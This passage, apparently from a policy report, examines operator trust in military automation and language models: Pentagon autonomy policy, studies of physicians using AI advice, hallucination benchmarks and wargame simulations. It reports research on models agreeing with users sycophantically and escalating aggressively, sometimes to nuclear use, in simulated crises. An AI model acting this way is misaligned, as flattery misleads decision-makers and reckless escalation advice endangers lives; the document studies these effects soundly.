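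The researchers studied reliance by observing behaviour. They spent a month with soldiers who were receiving new equipment, starting before the training, and fixed audio recorders to uniforms and cameras to operators. These recordings could show whether an operator had checked a machine's output or only remembered doing so, a problem that arose with the airline pilots and the false fire warning. The researchers also measured performance and reliance in a virtual environment that included mistakes soldiers and machines had made in earlier exercises.

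The live-fire trial came closest to a test of calibration. The drones worked better for some of the three groups than for others, so calibrated trust should have differed between the groups by the end. However, Mezzacappa and colleagues published no comparison between the groups. They were still analysing the data in 2025 and expected future funding to pay for a full interpretation.

By then, CaTE had developed a way to collect evidence but had not published a measure of whether soldiers trust a given weapon too much or too little. Commanders could not yet use its results to decide whether a crew was ready.

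### What policy requires of training and testing

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also review this training periodically. Operators and commanders should understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to deceive it.

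The directive calls for realistic tests before a system enters service and further tests after it is modified. The services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that make more testing necessary. Displays must give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. The display requirements address the faults that confused the crew of Gettysburg and, by Hawley's account, the officer who brought Patriot's launchers to ready.

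Michael Horowitz's office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he points out that it does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite it as if it did.

The directive is weak on how the services should check that training has worked. It tells officials to set minimum thresholds for the reliability of autonomous functions, but has no equivalent requirement for operators. It does not state how many wrong labels a trained crew should catch, or how many correct ones it should accept. A service could therefore certify operators who have completed a course but have not shown that they can tell good advice from bad.

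It does acknowledge that excessive caution has drawbacks, as its definition of failure explains that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". International texts are more one-sided. Kahn and colleagues quote a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, and a provisional United Nations text from May 2025. The quoted passages from both call for states to reduce automation bias but do not mention algorithm aversion.

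Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before its development and again before it enters service. At the second review, they check that operator training and displays are adequate. Weapons that autonomously defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from this process. The exemption probably covers many uses of Patriot and Aegis, though the services must still train and certify the crews.

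The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a program like Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would have required the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's draft repeated the directive's requirement for human judgement.

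The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. It also gave officials 120 days to introduce a curriculum for national security staff on what AI can and cannot do, and to submit standard methods for testing AI. A general AI curriculum could teach people that systems fail, but operators would still need practice with the failures of their own equipment.

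The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks to American troops. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and requested an answer by 26 June.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described an update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

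## What changes when the advisor is a language model

Patriot displayed only a few kinds of label, so the Army could in principle have counted how often each one was wrong and told its crews. This would be harder with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, because it will answer almost any question in ordinary language. A staff officer might use one in a single morning to summarise intelligence reports, check a point of law and estimate how much fuel a convoy needs. The officer could infer very little about the accuracy of the fuel estimate from the quality of the summaries.

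### How the advice differs

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says language models might strengthen automation bias because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible and because they advise on a wide range of subjects. A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the effect of fluency plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Models may also agree with the user too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose an analyst thinks a truck is 60 per cent likely to be a missile launcher, and asks a model that reads such evidence correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the model judges independently and agrees, the probability rises to 86 per cent. If it agrees automatically half the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement raises the probability only to 69 per cent. Its disagreement lowers the probability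 to 27 per cent in both cases. The analyst should therefore give less weight to the model's agreement, but not to its disagreement. Better still, the analyst could ask the model without revealing the suspicion.

When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, a wrong judgement at one step can also affect later ones. By the time an officer reads the final plan, the original mistake may be hard to find.

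### How well people judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see this confidence figure.

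The researchers scored the estimates by pairing right answers with wrong ones and measuring how often the right answer had received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 per cent, while the participants, who read the models' explanations, scored 59 to 60 per cent. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful.

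Participants also overestimated how accurate the models were, but this finding is weaker evidence of overtrust. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55 per cent of its questions correctly. A participant who expected it to do as well as it usually did would have seemed to overestimate it.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot wrong answers. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made people less confident. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

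But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and learning that an answer was doubtful didn't give them a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33 per cent of the time and the model's 39 per cent. An honest expression of doubt is more useful to someone who can look for other evidence or decline to act, as an analyst reviewing a target usually can.

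The models in these experiments are very old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to recognise.

### Physicians who could check the sources

People who know the subject might be better at judging a model's advice. Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from physicians, who, like intelligence analysts, must weigh incomplete information from several sources.

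In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

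The table covers the decisions in which either CORA or the physician's first answer was right, but not both.

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 121 decisions; 93 physicians switched to the right answer (77%) | 50 decisions; 17 switched (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 23 decisions; 15 gave up the right answer (65%) | 25 decisions; 2 gave it up (8%) |

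Chanda and colleagues stress the 15 cases in the lower left, in which physicians abandoned a right answer because a citation seemed to support a wrong one. That danger is real, but the table also shows physicians making the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. When no citation seemed to help, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements, and physicians usually rejected its answer. The counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of all decisions, so physicians who always accepted its answer would have been right more often than those in the study, by about five percentage points.

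The study can't establish that the citations caused the errors. The physicians had to rate the citations separately from the answer, but a physician who already believed the answer might still have judged the source more generously. The lower row also covers only 48 decisions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared physicians who received some wrong AI recommendations with others who received only correct ones. The newsletter AI-Rx gives figures that appear to come from this trial, with accuracy of 84.9 per cent in the control group and 14 points lower in the group with flawed advice. Both groups had AI advice, so the difference between them does not support the newsletter's claim that exposure to AI caused the drop. The figures suggest that training in AI did not fully protect physicians from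 its errors, but do not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a study in real clinics, found less sign of deference. Researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. The physicians evidently weren't copying its text wholesale. But the notes could also look alike because the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, so the result does not show how they would have handled a mistake by the chatbot.

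### When a person makes the model's answer worse

CORA's users did better than physicians alone but worse than CORA alone. That is the usual pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

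| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| The same, when the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

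The last two rows matter most for anyone deciding whether to add a human check. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

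If they are right, human review will lose some of its value as models improve, because a reviewer who can no longer do the task well will have trouble choosing which answers to overrule. But the meta-analysis measured performance on experimental tasks. For legal and moral reasons, a commander may need a person to approve a strike even if this makes the decision slightly less accurate.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models, but later trials have broadly agreed with them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for physicians with the model and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that was not statistically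 significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials with better results for physicians. In one, GPT-4 raised their scores on decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Neither trial showed that physicians with AI clearly beat AI alone. Most such trials use written cases, in which somebody has already chosen the relevant facts, and this probably favours the model. A physician at a bedside, or an analyst with a source of doubtful loyalty, may know something the model cannot find out.

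### Why trust in one model does not transfer to another

An operator who has learned how far to trust one language model may have to start again with the next. A test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows how much the leading models differ. It asks hard questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering, and lets a model decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is:

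wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. The calculation excludes right answers, so a rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

The table uses the October results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) to estimate what a user would see in 100 questions. The firm's overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, which makes it possible to calculate Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy.

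| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Share of right and wrong answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% | about 79% |

An officer who had worked with Argon would have good reason to believe nearly all of its definite answers. If the officer then switched to Opus and trusted its answers as readily, about one accepted answer in five would be wrong. Opus is still better for some purposes, because it gives about 17 more right answers per 100 questions. Argon is the better choice on these questions if a wrong answer does even slightly more harm than a right one does good.

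A new version of the same product can also behave differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59 per cent in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The newer model still scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' general index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol also improved overall, but lost 14 points on a test about software because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. A user who knew only that the new version was better would have no reason to look for missing facts. Updates can also come quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days.

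The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Argon scored 15 per cent on the test in September and 4 per cent in October. Between those results, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised others that contained errors. Rates published by other sources may measure something else. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent and, within hours, as 2 per cent. Neither figure measures how often Astra is wrong about Iranian radars. An analyst's organisation would have to find that out by testing Astra on questions about radars, and repeat the test after each update.

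### Language models in wargames

Much less public evidence exists about military users. Most of it concerns the choices models make when researchers put them in charge of a simulated country.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which all five models tended to escalate suddenly, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Another study compared seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios, using 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played certain countries, including the United States.

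A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their choices substantially depending on how the scenario was framed, and failed to account for differences between opponents. The paper also describes a tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions in a game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous, and Anthropic's adapted more flexibly. An officer's experience with one model's strategic advice is therefore a poor guide to another's, even if both models get their facts right.

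These models are also old, and a game has no real deaths to make anyone cautious. The larger gap is that the studies measured what models chose, but an aggressive recommendation is dangerous only if somebody follows it. Researchers could measure whether planners follow flawed advice by giving some staffs sound advice and others subtly flawed advice, as the trial in Pakistan did with physicians, and comparing their plans.

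### Which lessons from air defence carry over

Base rates matter as much for a language model as for a radar. Suppose an analyst asks a model to search 10,000 intercepted messages, of which 20 concern a planned attack. If the model finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, only about 15 per cent of the messages it returns will be relevant. Patriot could show only a symbol for each false missile, but a language model can write a convincing paragraph about each of the roughly 100 harmless messages it flags.

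Like the watch team on Gettysburg, users also need to know when a system has quietly got worse. A model that normally searches a document library may still produce an answer when the search finds nothing useful. CORA's search found enough evidence, by the system's own measure, for only 45.5 per cent of the 4,855 questions in its main test set. If a notice showed that the search had failed, users would know to treat the answer with more suspicion. Armed forces can prevent surprise updates by keeping to a version they have tested, but they then miss improvements in later versions.

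The third lesson that carries over is that trust is dangerous when it rests on easy cases or, as with Patriot crews, on apparent success against Scuds. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The advice was a category on a fixed scale and did not come from a real AI system, so the effect may be larger or smaller with language models. But people who use language models also tend to begin with tasks that the model does well.

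Time pressure is the clearest difference. The Patriot crews had a minute at most, while an officer reading a model's draft can usually open the source, ask a colleague or wait until morning. The extra time should help, but only if people spend it on evidence that could show the answer is wrong. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial spent almost nine minutes on each case and still gained little from a model that outscored them.

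Air-defence training is also a poor template because it prepares crews for a narrow task. Instructors can rehearse each of the main ways a radar mislabels an aircraft, but a language model might be wrong about law, fuel and enemy intentions in more ways than anyone could list. People trained on one kind of failure often miss another. Officers will probably learn more from practising with a model on the few tasks they use it for.

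A label from the Patriot missile system is either right or wrong, so researchers can easily classify an operator's decision to follow or reject it. A ten-page plan from a language model may be sound except for one false assumption or one missing unit. An officer who corrects the assumption and accepts the rest has neither fully followed nor fully rejected the advice. To measure reliance, researchers would have to plant errors in the plan and record which ones the officer finds, along with any sound parts the officer removes.
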